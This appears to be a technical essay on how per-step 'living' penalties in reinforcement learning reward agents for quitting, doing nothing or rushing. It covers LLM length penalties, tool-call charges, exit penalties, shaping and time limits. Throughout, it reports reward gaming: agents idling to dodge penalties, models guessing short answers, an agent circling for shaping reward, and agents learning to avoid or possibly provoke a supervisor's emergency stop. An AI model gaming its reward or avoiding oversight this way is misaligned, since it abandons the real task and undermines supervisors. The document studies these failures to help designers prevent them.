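An agent that is penalized only for its actions can avoid the penalty by doing nothing until time runs out, so it doesn't need to end the episode early or pause it. Increasing the penalty for bad endings won't change that, because the agent never has to reach one.

Doing nothing works like a free exit worth 0. If an attempt takes N actions at a cost of c each and earns G with probability p, acting is worthwhile only if

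p > cN/G.

If an attempt takes ten actions, each with a penalty of 0.05, and success earns a reward of 1, the agent needs a better than 50% chance of success to expect a positive return. If success earns nothing, the expected return is negative whatever the chance of success.

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) study language-model agents that do tasks such as phoning a bank for a customer. Such an agent can break a rule, for example by calling outside business hours, and still complete the task, so a reward for completing it doesn't discourage the violation. Li and Shi use a program to check each action against fixed rules and subtract a penalty when the agent breaks one. Permitted actions carry no penalty, but an agent can also avoid every penalty by doing nothing, which they call the inaction trap.

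To isolate the trap, Li and Shi trained a model with 30 billion parameters to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. In one condition, the only signal was a penalty for each step that caused an error, with no reward for finishing the proof. Success fell to about zero in all three runs. Under the three signals without a penalty, which rewarded valid steps or progress, the model continued to produce successful proofs in every run. When Li and Shi combined the penalty with a reward for progress, two runs collapsed and the third reached 100% success.

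Keeping a reward for completing the task gave much better results. They trained a smaller model on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing computer commands, and penalized destructive commands such as deleting a database. The figures are averages over five runs:

| | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
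| Productive actions per episode | About 4 | About 13 |

The difference in tasks completed is smaller than the variation between runs. The agent took about three times as many productive actions, so it didn't avoid the penalty by becoming passive. But both versions failed at nearly every task, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty would reduce success on tasks the model can usually do. On simpler simulated tasks in system administration and customer service, the agents succeeded often and broke almost no rules.

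The full method adds other safeguards to the task reward by rewarding the agent for following a rule, giving it a few demonstrations, and phasing out the extra rewards and penalties once it behaves well. Without the compliance rewards and demonstrations, the agents didn't reliably learn to succeed while following the rules.

These additions matter because a task reward may have no effect early in training. Li and Shi's training method has the model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all get the same task reward, and only the penalties distinguish them. Suppose four failed attempts break 0, 1, 2 and 3 rules, with a penalty of 0.1 per violation. The average score is −0.15, so training reinforces the attempt with no violations, even if the agent avoided them only by doing almost nothing. The wolf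 had a similar problem because it received penalties for chasing long before it caught its first sheep.

Rewards for useful steps can keep an agent acting even when it almost never succeeds. In a software-repair test, a model trained with the task reward alone took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. When penalties for bad habits and rewards for useful steps such as running tests were added, this rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in the other. The model fixed almost no bugs with or without these additions. Some of the increase in productive actions is unsurprising, since the new rewards were given for those same actions.

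Rules that have nothing to do with success are especially likely to cause inaction. On a simulated airline help desk, general rules such as confirming before making a call led the agent to stop making risky calls within a few rounds of training. Rules based on the airline's procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, didn't have this effect, because a correct change requires the lookup anyway.

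### Charging for tool calls

Designers have a similar problem with language models that can use tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Each call takes time and money, so a designer may want to penalize it. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training may lead a model to avoid tools instead of learning when they help. A model that has just started using a search engine may not use it well enough for the benefit to outweigh the penalty.

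*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) penalizes only unnecessary tool calls. A second language model judges whether a competent model could have answered the question without the tool. For example, a web search on a mathematics problem counts as unnecessary, however well the model worded the query.

This depends on the judge being right, because each mistaken penalty discourages a useful action. In a customer-service test, Li and Shi compared fixed rules with a model judging its own violations. The self-judging model caught every violation, but about 6% of the violations it reported weren't real. Agents trained on its judgements never completed a task, while agents trained on the fixed rules completed 33% on average. The 33% is a rough figure, because there were only three runs and they differed widely.

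### A penalty that shortened episodes by improving the agent

A per-step penalty can also shorten episodes for the reason the designer intended. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as cooling a mug and putting it away. At each step the agent types a command and reads the result, and it has 50 steps to finish. The agent receives a penalty of 1/40 of the reward for success whenever a step's result repeats a text it has already read in that episode.

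Doing nothing doesn't avoid this penalty. An agent that keeps repeating a failed command sees the same message and is charged each time, and after 40 charges it has lost as much as success would have earned. It can't quit early, because an episode ends only when the agent succeeds or runs out of steps. The agent can avoid the charge only by finding something new or finishing the task.

The researchers trained two copies of a small model with identical settings, except that only one had the penalty, and tested each on 128 episodes. They also tested both in rooms that the models hadn't encountered in training:

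| | Success, no penalty | Success, penalty | Average steps, no penalty | Average steps, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar rooms | 39.1% | 57.8% | 37.9 | 31.0 |
| New rooms | 34.4% | 52.3% | 40.5 | 32.7 |

Failed episodes last the full 50 steps, so we can work out the average length of successful ones from the table. In the familiar rooms, it was about 19 steps without the penalty and 17 with it. If successful episodes had stayed at 19 steps, the higher success rate alone would have lowered the overall average from 37.9 to about 32. More frequent success therefore accounts for nearly six of the seven steps saved in the familiar rooms, and about five of the eight saved in the new rooms.

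The training record fits this explanation. Halfway through training, the penalized agent repeated itself on 52% of steps, compared with 66% for the other agent. But both agents were succeeding about 21% of the time, and their episodes averaged 44.8 steps. The penalized agent's episodes became shorter than the other's only once it was succeeding more often. These figures come from one training run per agent, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

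Average episode length falls whether an agent finishes sooner or gives up sooner, so designers who use a step penalty should record the lengths of successful and failed episodes separately.

### Paying for every token

A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe this as a reinforcement learning problem in which each token is an action and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-answer token or reaches a length limit. A language model can therefore end the episode at any point, whereas an agent in BookGrid has to walk to an exit first.

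Many language models reason at length before answering, which makes them slower and more expensive to run. To discourage this, designers often add a length penalty in training. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus c for every token. The charge per token is a living penalty, and the model can end the episode early by giving a short answer that skips the reasoning the question needed.

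The break-even formula applies with probabilities of a correct answer in place of the exit rewards. Suppose full reasoning takes n tokens and is right with probability p, while a quick guess takes m tokens and is right with probability g. The model earns more by guessing when

c > (p − g)/(n − m).

If the extra reasoning doesn't improve accuracy, any penalty favours the shorter answer, as the designer intended. But a large enough penalty makes the model give up accuracy when the extra reasoning does improve it.

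*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tested this kind of penalty, at 0.005 per token, on a small model with one billion parameters. The table compares the model before and after 50 training steps on four sets of arithmetic problems. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the average reward including the penalty.

| Problem set | Correct answers | Average tokens | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
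| GSM8K | 53.9% → 35.6% | 78.4 → 29.4 | 0.15 → 0.21 |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3% → 8.1% | 97.3 → 39.5 | −0.33 → −0.12 |
| SVAMP | 64.3% → 54.3% | 40.1 → 16.6 | 0.44 → 0.46 |
| MultiArith | 97.8% → 83.9% | 41.3 → 17.7 | 0.77 → 0.75 |

Accuracy fell on all four sets, but the average reward rose on three of them. On GSM8K, long and short answers earn the same reward at a penalty of about 0.0037 per token. The penalty was 0.005, so the model earned more with short answers even though it got more problems wrong. More training with the same reward would probably not restore the lost accuracy. On MultiArith, the break-even penalty is about 0.0059, so the shorter answers earned slightly less.

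On GSM-Hard, the most extreme case, the original model's average reward was −0.33, so it would have received a higher reward by stopping after one token and getting every problem wrong.

### Charging only for correct answers

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common alternative in which a correct answer earns 1 minus the token charge and a wrong answer earns 0, whatever its length. Trying a problem is then better than giving up as long as a correct answer would still earn more than zero, even if the chance of success is low. On GSM-Hard, this would raise the penalty at which giving up at once breaks even from about 0.0016 per token to about 0.010, so a penalty of 0.005 would no longer make giving up worthwhile.

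Guessing quickly can still earn more reward than reasoning at length if some guesses are right. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with 5,000 tokens of reasoning and 30% of the time with a 100-token guess. Guessing earns more once the penalty exceeds about 0.00010 per token if it applies to every answer, or about 0.00013 if it applies only to correct answers. Penalizing only correct answers protects long reasoning much more on hard problems, where most attempts fail, than on problems the model usually solves.

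*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) compared the two approaches. Every model received a bonus for short correct answers, and some also received a penalty for long wrong ones. All the models with the penalty eventually collapsed, even at the smallest of the three penalty weights. On one set of mathematics problems, for example, collapse meant that average reasoning length fell below 500 tokens and accuracy stayed at least 5% below its peak for 200 training steps.

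Without the penalty on wrong answers, one run used 59% fewer tokens and kept an accuracy of 84.4%. A second run with the same settings but a different random start collapsed partway through training. Not penalizing wrong answers removes one incentive to give up, but it doesn't make training reliable.

*Think Dense, Not Long* likewise reports that simply adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often makes models worse. Designers have responded by adjusting the penalty during training. The 2025 survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* describes one method that turns the penalty off when accuracy drops and another that limits the reward for shortening, to prevent what it calls "length collapse" early in training.

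Discounting would have much the same effect as applying the length penalty only to correct answers. With a discount factor of 0.9999, a correct answer after 5,000 tokens is worth about 0.61, and a wrong one is still worth 0. Yang and colleagues note that nearly all systems for training language models use a discount factor of 1, and that hardly anyone has tried a lower one to control length.

### When the extra reasoning is waste

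On easy questions, a model can often skip most of its reasoning without becoming less accurate. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model could still solve GSM8K problems after training with a length penalty cut its reasoning by 90%. The penalty shortened a smaller model's reasoning much less. The paper also warns that accuracy falls sharply once answers become shorter than a model needs, so a penalty may look harmless until answers become that short.

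Shortening answers can even improve accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) trained three models with several kinds of length control and found that accuracy rose with answer length up to a point and then fell. With longer reasoning, the answer a model gave most often was more likely to be right, but its individual answers also varied more. The best penalty strength differed between models and methods, so a designer can't simply copy a value that worked elsewhere.

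*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) found that a length penalty worked "surprisingly well" on a task with two possible answers. The penalty grew in proportion to length, up to 0.5. The incentive to guess can still be strong on such a task, because a random guess is right half the time. If a correct answer earns 1, reasoning that uses half the maximum length has to be right more than 75% of the time to earn more than an immediate guess. The paper suggests that balancing accuracy and length may be harder in long-form writing.

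A penalty that treats all reasoning alike can remove useful reasoning along with repetition. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), about a model that suggests search queries, notes that an output may be short because the user's intent was obvious or because the model guessed a popular query without using the information it had, while a long output may be repetitive or may contain an inference the model needed. When the developers kept pushing for shorter outputs, the model stopped reasoning before it had learned to produce well-grounded queries without reasoning.

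*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tried to penalize only unnecessary reasoning steps. A fixed penalty on every step badly reduced accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Concentrating the penalty on the steps that contributed least cut the average answer from 4,676 tokens to 3,486 with no loss of accuracy. Unlike a fixed penalty, this method requires an estimate of how much each step contributes.

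The most favourable result comes from a length limit instead of a charge per token. In *DLER* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA cut answers off at a set length during training. Their models wrote over 70% less and were more accurate than those from the earlier methods they compared. The researchers attribute previous losses of accuracy to problems in training, such as models losing variety in their answers too early, rather than to the simplicity of the penalty.

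But a limit creates a different incentive from a per-token penalty. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, a correct answer earns the same reward at 3,000 tokens as at 100, so the model gains nothing by guessing while it still has tokens left to reason. *DLER* is good evidence that much of the reasoning was unnecessary, but it doesn't show that a per-token penalty is safe.

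## Keeping the hurry without paying for the exit

Besides a length limit, designers have several other methods that aim to keep an agent hurrying to the goal while leaving it nothing to gain from stopping early at a bad exit.

The table compares them on the earlier example task, where finishing takes 20 moves and earns 1, the bad exit takes 5 moves and earns −1, and the break-even penalty is 0.133. Suppose the living penalty is 0.2 and the episode has a time limit of 100 steps. The table gives the agent's return from finishing, taking the bad exit, and waiting for the limit. Only the fourth row uses discounting.

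| Change to the reward | Finish | Take the bad exit | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | −2 | −20 |
| The bad exit earns −20 | −3 | −21 | −20 |
| The penalty continues after the bad exit | −3 | −21 | −20 |
| No penalty, discount factor of 0.95 | 0.36 | −0.77 | 0 |
| A bonus of 0.25 per step | 2 | −0.75 | 5 |
| No step can earn less than zero | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first three repairs make finishing the best choice. The bonus makes waiting the best choice, and clipping removes the hurry altogether.

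### Making the exit worse

The simplest repair is an exit penalty, a one-time loss for ending the episode badly. How large it needs to be depends on what the agent would do otherwise. An agent that knows how to finish gets −3, so the exit only has to be worth less than −2. An agent that hasn't learned to finish may be comparing the exit with a wait until the time limit. If it leaves at step t and the limit is H, it avoids H − t living penalties, so leaving is worse than waiting only if the exit costs more than

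c(H − t).

The remaining living penalty is 19 at step 5 and 10 at step 50. A fixed exit penalty that works at every step has to be slightly more than cH, the per-step penalty times the step limit, which is 20 here and would be 200 with a limit of 1,000 steps. Discounting caps the remaining living penalty at c/(1 − γ), or 20 with a discount factor of 0.99, however long the limit is. In the wolf game, with a 60-second round, the penalty for hitting a boulder would have to be more than 6 points instead of 1 to make it worse than an unsuccessful chase.

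This guarantee covers an agent that leaves on purpose. But an agent that is still learning also reaches bad exits by accident, and a large exit penalty makes every attempt riskier. Suppose an attempt takes 20 moves and ends at the goal with probability p and at the bad exit otherwise. The exit penalty then has to be large enough that trying beats quitting and small enough that trying beats waiting:

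| Chance of success | Trying beats quitting if the exit costs more than | Trying beats waiting if the exit costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 33 |
| 20% | 14 | 20.25 |
| 15% | 19 | 19 |
| 10% | 29 | 17.9 |

When the chance of success is below 15%, trying is never the best choice, whatever the exit penalty. The agent quits if the penalty is small, and if it is large, learns to stay where it is until time runs out, which is the inaction trap again. Reducing the living penalty from 0.2 to 0.01 per step helps more, because it lowers the threshold to about 8%.

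Robot designers use large exit penalties. Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정*, a page about training a humanoid robot in the simulator Isaac Lab, reproduces a reward function that weights termination at −200 and matching the commanded forward speed at 1. The robot's rewards are these weights multiplied by other quantities, but the weights still show how heavily the designers penalize termination.

An exit penalty can also replace a per-step penalty in training language models. In *ESPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stop an answer during training when the model's word choices and predicted score suggest that it has gone wrong. Each token before the stop gets zero reward, and the stop gets a single penalty. They argue that penalizing each suspicious token would push the model to narrow its choice of words instead of solving the problem. A single penalty probably leaves some of that incentive, because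 the model can still avoid a stop by keeping to its most likely words.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, ESPO scored 46.3% on a set of AIME competition problems, compared with 45.3% for standard training, and used about 22% fewer tokens. A version that stopped answers at random at the same rate scored 42.4%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ESPO also cuts off some answers that would have recovered.

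### Charging on after the exit

The designer can instead let the living penalties continue after a bad exit. The exit then leads to an absorbing state that costs c per step until the time limit. An agent that leaves at step t through an exit worth X gets

X − ct − c(H − t) = X − cH.

The time of leaving cancels out, so the agent saves nothing by leaving early. Finishing in n moves returns G − cn. However large the living penalty, this is higher than the return from leaving whenever the goal is worth more than the exit and the agent can reach the goal within the limit.

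In effect, the continuing charge is an exit penalty that shrinks as less time is left. A fixed exit reward of −20 gives the same return if the agent exits at step 5, but if the agent exits by mistake at step 50, its return is −30 under the fixed reward and −21 under the continuing charge.

The per-step penalty has to stop at the goal. If it continued there, every episode would have the same total penalty, cH, and an undiscounted agent would have no reason to reach the goal sooner.

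Like a large exit penalty, the continuing penalty makes the agent more cautious about accidents. In BookGrid, with the textbook's penalty of 0.04 and a limit of 100 steps, falling into the −1 exit early in the episode now brings a total penalty of about 4.8. In the two squares beside that exit, the agent therefore pushes against the wall or the edge until it slips away, as it did in the original grid at a penalty of 0.01.

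Another option is to prevent the bad ending. The cliff-walking grid does this by sending the agent back to the start. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate recovery controller for walking robots, which takes over when the robot leaves a safe region and steers it back towards standing upright. If the task had a living penalty, the penalty would still apply during the recovery.

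On three simulated robots, this reduced falls during training by factors of 255, 43 and 21 compared with a standard method, and the final reward was at least as high. But the designer needs a working recovery controller before training starts, and on the four-legged Ant, 8.7% of the controller's interventions still ended in a fall. Daneshmand and colleagues also assume that the controller stays in place after training, so the robot may have learned to rely on it.

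### A goal reward with discounting

If the designer drops the living penalty and discounts a reward at the goal, the agent still has a reason to hurry. Waiting returns zero. If every ending other than the goal is worth zero or less, exiting early is never better than waiting, and reaching the goal is better than either. This no longer holds if a bad ending has a positive reward, as the pits did in Jueng's edited grids.

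An unskilled agent may still prefer not to try for the goal. If the goal is worth 1, the bad exit is worth −1, and both are equally far away, an attempt has a positive expected return only if it succeeds more than half the time.

The larger drawback is slow learning. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, note that when goal states are rare, so are rewards, and the agent needs more experience to learn. Koenig's 20-step corridor is an extreme case. Discounting makes distant goals even harder to learn about. With a discount factor of 0.95, a goal 200 steps away is worth about 0.00004, which small errors in the agent's value estimates can easily hide.

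### Adding guidance that cancels out

A designer can speed up learning by adding rewards for progress, but these can create new loopholes. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 1998 agent that was meant to ride a bicycle to a goal. It received extra reward for progress and learned to ride in circles to collect that reward repeatedly.

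Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that one kind of added reward avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In an undiscounted episode that goes from A to B to C, the extra rewards are Φ(B) − Φ(A) and Φ(C) − Φ(B). The two Φ(B) terms cancel, leaving Φ(C) − Φ(A). An agent that rides in a circle ends where it began and gains nothing. In general, over N steps, the discounted sum is

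γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

This is a telescoping sum, in which all the terms between the first and last cancel. The potential of the starting state, Φ(s₀), is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't affect which policy is best.

The potential assigned to the last state can change which policy is optimal. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the state before them has a potential of zero, entering the first earns 1,000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above about 0.1. Grześ proposes setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. The discounted shaping rewards then sum to −Φ(s₀) under every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

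This condition explains why a living penalty isn't a harmless addition. Suppose the designer gives every state the same potential, c/(1 − γ). Each ordinary step then earns

γc/(1 − γ) − c/(1 − γ) = −c,

which looks exactly like a living penalty. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the match breaks down at terminal states, where the potential has to be zero. The last step should therefore earn −c/(1 − γ), not −c. With a penalty of 0.04 and a discount factor of 0.9, that is a final charge of 0.4. It equals the cost of paying the penalty forever, so it takes back everything the agent would have saved by ending the episode. An ordinary living penalty leaves this final charge out, and the total then depends on the episode's length. Without discounting, a constant potential adds nothing to any step,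 so it can't reproduce a living penalty at all.

Potential-based shaping doesn't fix a reward that already favours quitting. In the example task with a penalty of 0.2, the bad exit is the best choice with or without shaping. A designer can avoid this by combining shaping with a discounted goal reward instead of a living penalty. The discount gives the agent a reason to hurry, the potential guides it towards the goal, and the bad exit remains worse than reaching the goal.

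How much shaping helps depends on the agent's initial value estimates. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping leads to the same updates as leaving the rewards unshaped and adding each state's potential to the initial estimates. Koenig's optimistic starting values are a simple case, in which every state has the same potential.

Müller and Kudenko tested how much an agent's initial value estimates matter on a 25-by-25 grid with a reward only at the goal. They used the true optimal values as the potential, which should be the best guidance a potential can give. A Q-learning agent whose estimates started at zero learned quickly. Agents whose estimates started at 1 or −1 still hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 steps.

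Müller and Kudenko suggest correcting for poor initial estimates by shifting the potential of every nonterminal state by a constant. With a step reward of −1, a discount factor of 0.99 and estimates that start at zero, the shift adds 1 to the reward for ordinary steps, which cancels the penalty. But the potential of a terminal state must stay at zero, so the shift adds 100 to the reward for the step into any ending. The best policy is unchanged, but early in training the agent receives a large reward for reaching whichever ending it finds first. Müller and Kudenko warn that their method can therefore make an agent concentrate on a poor ending, or avoid all endings if the reward added there is negative.

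Setting the last potential to zero also causes a problem when a time limit cuts episodes off. Cipollone and colleagues observe that if only the goal earns a reward, every episode that misses the goal then has the same return. An agent that stopped one step from the goal scores no better than one that never left the start.

One approach keeps the nonzero potentials and trains two learners on the same experience. The first learns from the shaped rewards and chooses the actions, while the second learns only from the original rewards and supplies the final policy. With a suitable learning algorithm, the second learner still converges to the best policy for the original task, even though the first may not.

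### Alive bonuses and clipping

Designers can also counter a living penalty with an alive bonus, a positive reward for every step on which a robot hasn't fallen. If the bonus is b and the penalty is c, the net living reward is b − c. A bonus larger than the penalty creates survival bias, which suits a robot that only has to keep walking.

In a task with a goal, an agent that finishes in n moves gives up the bonuses it could have collected by waiting, so finishing is better only if

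G > (b − c)(H − n).

In the example task, a bonus of 0.25 leaves a net reward of 0.05 per step. The agent would give up 80 steps of this reward by finishing, a total of 4, which is more than the goal's reward of 1. A bonus of 0.2 would avoid both biases, but it would cancel the penalty and remove the reason to hurry.

LeggedGym-Ex, an extension of the robot-training code legged_gym, can instead clip negative reward totals. Its guide, *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, shows how the program adds up the separate rewards and penalties for each step and, if only_positive_rewards is on, replaces any negative total with zero. No step can then lower the return, so the robot can't improve its score by falling over to avoid future penalties.

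But clipping removes the difference between bad and very bad steps. Steps with totals of −0.2 and −5 both count as zero, and an untrained robot may have many of each. Clipping can also reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose one gait earns 0.5 on each of ten steps, while another earns 1 on nine steps and −10 on the tenth, perhaps because of a violent jerk. The totals are 5 and −1. After clipping, they are 5 and 9, so the gait with the jerk scores higher.

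In a task where most steps earn only a living penalty, clipping removes the penalty. It also removes the −1 at a bad exit if that is included in the same total, so the designer has to add any exit penalty after clipping. The guide's code records each reward and penalty before it clips the total, so anyone checking the results may find that the recorded amounts add up to less than the robot received.

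### Endings that only interrupt the task

In the episodes discussed so far, no rewards or penalties could follow the ending. Many episodes stop for other reasons, such as a time limit added to give the agent varied practice. The learning algorithm needs to treat these stops differently when it computes a step's target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the future.

*rl-triton* (2026), a paper on software for these calculations, distinguishes terminated steps from truncated ones. The learner treats future rewards as zero after a terminated step, but after a truncated step it still uses an estimate of the rewards that would have followed.

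With a living penalty, treating a time limit as a true ending makes running out of time look like success. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the agent is 50 steps from the goal when the limit arrives. The remaining penalties have a discounted sum of −39.5. A learner that treats the limit as a truncation uses a target of −40.1 for the last step. A learner that treats it as an ending uses −1, the same target as for a step that reaches the goal. If the agent can't observe the time remaining, the same square will also get very different targets depending on when the agent is there.

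Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend treating two kinds of time limit differently. If the agent has only a fixed time to do the task, the limit is part of the environment, and the agent should receive the time remaining as an input. If the limit exists only for training, the learner should estimate the value of continuing past it. They report that ignoring this distinction can lead to poor policies and unstable training. Robot code often lets the designer make the distinction. In LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot_config.py*, for example, episodes last 20 seconds, and by default the learning algorithm receives a signal when one has timed out.

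The same distinction affects two of the repairs above. When the penalty continues after a bad exit, the remaining total depends on the time left, so the agent should be able to observe that time. Grześ's rule about zero potentials at a time limit applies to a learner that treats the limit as an ending. A learner that estimates the value of continuing should instead keep the state's usual potential, because shaping has already lowered that estimate by the same amount as the potential.

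An interruption can also come from a person. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study robots with an emergency stop that a supervisor presses when the robot does something unacceptable. They fine-tune a partly trained policy with a reward of −1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, and also reward the agent for staying close to the original policy.

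As a check, they set the reward for a stop to zero in a simulated moon-landing task, so fine-tuning should not have changed the original policy. When they treated each stop as the end of the episode, the agent learned to avoid stops anyway, and its success rate collapsed. By ending the episode, the agent lost all the later rewards for staying close to the original policy, which outweighed everything else. They fixed the problem by treating stops as truncations.

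A living penalty has the opposite effect. In their task, the future had a positive value, so the agent had reason to avoid a false ending. If every remaining step had carried a penalty, the same mistake would have given the agent a reason to provoke the supervisor. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on teaching cars to drive, explains that if the learner marks a collision as terminal, its value estimates count rewards only up to the first collision. This discourages crashing when the car is rewarded for progress, but when the car is penalized for time, it makes crashing seem less bad than it should.

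Truncation works only as well as the learner's estimate of the reward that would have followed. If a robot never continues from the states where its supervisor stops it, its estimate for those states is largely a guess.

It also doesn't specify the agent's task. In another of Pronovost and colleagues' experiments, the simulated supervisor stopped the lander only for descending too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid being stopped stayed away from the ground and never landed. An agent that was also rewarded for staying close to the original policy learned to land.

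## Does teaching the convention spread the mistake?

These repairs only help designers who realise they need one. If many designers learned from the same few gridworlds, they might all overlook the same problem. The argument that teaching spreads the mistake has four steps:

1. Many designers learn reinforcement learning from the same few gridworlds.
2. They carry the living penalty into the rewards they write themselves.
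3. They don't check whether the penalty is above the break-even value.
4. Rewards written by different people therefore have the same fault.

If teaching the convention spreads the mistake, asking a colleague to check a reward is less useful than it seems. Suppose each of three designers has a 20% chance of missing an early exit. All three would miss it 0.8% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but could miss it up to 20% of the time if the mistakes came from the same lesson.

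### How widely courses reuse the gridworld

Berkeley's material has spread well beyond Berkeley, as the credits on other instructors' slides show.

| Course | What it shares with Berkeley's |
|---|---|
| University of Washington, 2024 | Abbeel's slides, with the living reward and the four policies |
| University of Massachusetts Amherst, 2023 | Abbeel's slides, with the living reward and the four policies |
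| James Madison University, 2021 | Abbeel's slides, with the living reward |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Abbeel's slides in part, with the living reward |
| edX, an online course platform | Abbeel's own lecture, with the living reward |
| US Naval Academy | The same grid as Abbeel's |

Brown's *Intro/Refresher on MDPs and Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at the University of Utah, and Gopalan's *Markov Decision Processes Basics* also credit the Berkeley slides. The grid comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook, which has reached even further, with more than 1,500 universities using it by 2023.

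The programming assignments spread in a similar way. UC Berkeley's *The Pac-Man Projects* offers instructors elsewhere solutions, grading scripts and tournament software. In *The Pacman Projects*, a teaching assistant describes finding the assignments through a web search and using only some of them, with changes, in a course in 2015 and 2016. Students elsewhere may therefore get the living penalty without the exercises that show how it can go wrong.

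Students can also pick up the convention without seeing Berkeley's grid. Tulane University's *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, adapted from two other well-known courses, has a maze that the agent must escape as soon as possible. The reward is 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, and students have to say whether this works and suggest something better. A penalty for each step is an obvious answer, and it is safe if escaping is the only way to end the episode.

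The first step of the argument is therefore plausible, but a list of courses that credit the same slides can't show what share of working designers learned from them.

### Whether designers charge for time in their own rewards

Not all popular software pushes designers towards a living penalty. ViZDoom, a research platform based on the shooting game Doom, has a setting called living_reward, the same name as Berkeley's, but the name alone doesn't show that its developers took the idea from a course.

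FrozenLake, a practice task in the Gymnasium library, has no living penalty. Reza's slides *Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)* use it to teach a 2026 course at Drake University. The agent crosses a slippery eight-by-eight grid, earning 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, including when it falls into a hole. The slides list these zeros under "negative rewards", although they don't lower the return. Falling in earns the same as waiting, so the agent has no reason to look for a hole.

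A student who adds a living penalty to this task can easily give the agent an incentive to end episodes early. Suppose a hole is one move away, the goal is ten moves away and the agent doesn't slip. Falling in avoids nine moves of penalties but gives up a reward of 1, so the agent does better by falling in if the penalty is above about 0.11 per move. If falling in gave a reward of -1, this threshold would be twice as high.

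Research on self-driving cars gives a better idea of what designers do. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers and worked out the full reward function for ten of them, mostly by writing to the authors. Three of the ten have a constant living penalty, which is 0.1 in two cases and 0.01 in the other. A fourth gives +1 for every step, and the other six have no constant per-step reward or penalty.

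Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found a similar pattern in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. They cite two driving papers that penalize every time step and two that penalize standing still, compared with eight that reward speed and five that reward distance travelled. Some designers use a living penalty, but in driving most prefer to reward movement.

A language model could spread the convention more efficiently than any course, because it can write rewards for thousands of designers. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function, a program trains an agent on it, and the model revises the reward after seeing the results. Most of these rewards are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust the weights.

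But the rewards a single model writes can vary. In one run, a model wrote eight reward functions for a robot that had to press a button. The agent trained on the best one succeeded 89% of the time, and the agent trained on the worst never succeeded. Researchers could test the second step of the argument by counting how many of these generated rewards penalize each time step and how many give a higher return for ending the episode early than for finishing the task.

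### The courses show the failure themselves

The main objection to the third step is that students have already seen what can go wrong. The four-policy slide shows the agent heading for the bad exit when the living reward is −2.0, and Berkeley's instructors ask students to explain why the trapped Pac-Man rushes at a ghost. Gao's lecture notes discuss the effect of the living reward under headings such as "When life is painful".

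Stanford's *CS224R Spring 2026 Homework 2* (2026) has students train a Q-learning agent on a gridworld. *Q-Learning on a Gridworld from Absolute Zero*, the guide to that homework, describes a grid with two goals, one worth 10 that is seven moves from the start and one worth 5 that is four moves away. Without discounting, a penalty of 1 per step gives a return of 3 for the far goal and 1 for the near one. With a penalty of 2, the returns are −4 and −3, so the near goal is better. The break-even penalty is 5/3, or about 1.53 with the homework's discount factor of 0.98. In a third version, each step earns +1 and the best policy is to avoid both goals. The same homework also has a robot learn to hammer a nail, with a reward of 1 for finishing and no living penalty.

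In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a guest lecture at the University of Texas at Austin, Knox teaches designers how to check for the problem. Knox describes −1 per step until the goal as "highly common" and covers both the minimum-time task it suits and the danger of adding a constant to every reward. Students also learn to write down a bad outcome and a better one, add up the rewards for each, and compare the totals. The break-even comparison applies this method to an early exit and a completed task.

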